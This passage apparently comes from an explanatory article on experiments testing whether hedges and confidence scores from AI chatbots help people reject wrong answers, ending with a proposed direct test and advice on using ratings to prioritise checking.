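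| Kim and colleagues | No, hedges were random | Yes | First-person hedges helped people resist wrong answers |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Apparently, for whole-answer scores on seven questions | Yes | No reliable gain in accuracy |
| Mei and colleagues | Designed to | Yes, a limited number of times | More efficient checking than with simple labels |

Signal quality matters, but it can't explain the whole pattern, since random hedges helped in one experiment and fairly informative scores didn't in another. Kim and colleagues cite work by Radensky and colleagues on music recommendations, in which accurate confidence signals increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance. They also cite experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues, who highlighted uncertain parts of answers in a search task, and by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who did the same for code. Kim and colleagues say both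 sets of results support expressing uncertainty, especially when the estimates are well calibrated.

The form and position of the signal probably matter too. "I'm not sure, but it seems" replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, so people read the doubt before the explanation. In the later experiment, the whole-answer score appeared below one or more paragraphs of confident prose. For example, the text on Ocella called deep vein thrombosis a common side effect and explained why at length before giving an uncertainty of 42%. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, so a number at the end may come too late to undo that confidence.

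Numbers can sometimes help too. A 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that displaying a system's numerical confidence improved people's performance at classifying sentiment and answering questions. No experiment here gave one group a hedge and another group the same information as a percentage, so it remains a plausible guess that words work better.

Participants also differed in how often they accepted wrong answers when they saw no hedges or scores. The two medical experiments had similar designs, but this rate was 67.0% in 2023 and only 51.7% in the later study. First-person hedges lowered the 2023 rate to 52.2%, about the same as the later study's rate without hedges or scores. The later participants were more educated on average than the general public, had a search panel on the screen and, according to their comments, had often seen chatbots get things wrong.

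If hedges work mainly as a general reminder to be careful, they will help less when people are already careful. Villavicencio and colleagues report a 2024 finding that fits this idea. Metzger and colleagues reduced overtrust with disclaimers about a model's limitations, which don't point to any particular error. To help careful readers, a signal would have to identify the statements likely to be wrong, and the readers would need to know how to respond to it.

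Finally, doubting an answer is useful only if the reader can act on the doubt. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question automatically gives the right one, but if the question has four options, three remain. In a long report, the reader may have to find a specialist or read a difficult source. An experiment with yes-or-no questions therefore makes it look easier than it often is to get from doubt to the right answer, even when the questions are hard.

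### When readers ask for the confidence themselves

These experiments are indirect evidence about what happens when someone asks a chatbot today, "How confident are you in that date?" The researchers prepared the answers and signals in advance, mostly with models that developers have since replaced, and participants couldn't ask follow-up questions.

Confidence scores could be more effective when people ask for them. People who ask have already begun to doubt the answer, can choose the statement they care about, and are unlikely to overlook the reply. They can also ask what evidence would show whether the statement is true. But someone who asks may want a reason to stop checking, and could treat a reply of "95%" as one. This is a serious concern because people who saw scores for each step made fewer outside checks.

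How much confidence ratings help would also depend on the model. In the audit of questions about financial documents, checking the answers rated below 90 would have caught most of Claude Fable 5's errors but hardly any of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If people check less when a rating is high, that habit could be fairly harmless with one chatbot but let many errors through with another.

A direct test would have people put their own questions to a current model and randomly assign some of them to ask how confident it is. Everyone could search the web, and researchers would count how many false statements each group accepted and how many true ones it rejected. The test would also need a third group that received only a reminder to check the answers, because a reminder may produce much of the same benefit without a confidence score.

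Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to use ratings to decide what to check first than whether to check at all. Statements that would do serious harm if wrong need checking whatever their rating, and readers can spend their remaining time on the statements with low ratings. It may also help to ask the model to state each doubt in the sentence it concerns instead of giving a score at the end, though the evidence for that also comes from prepared answers.
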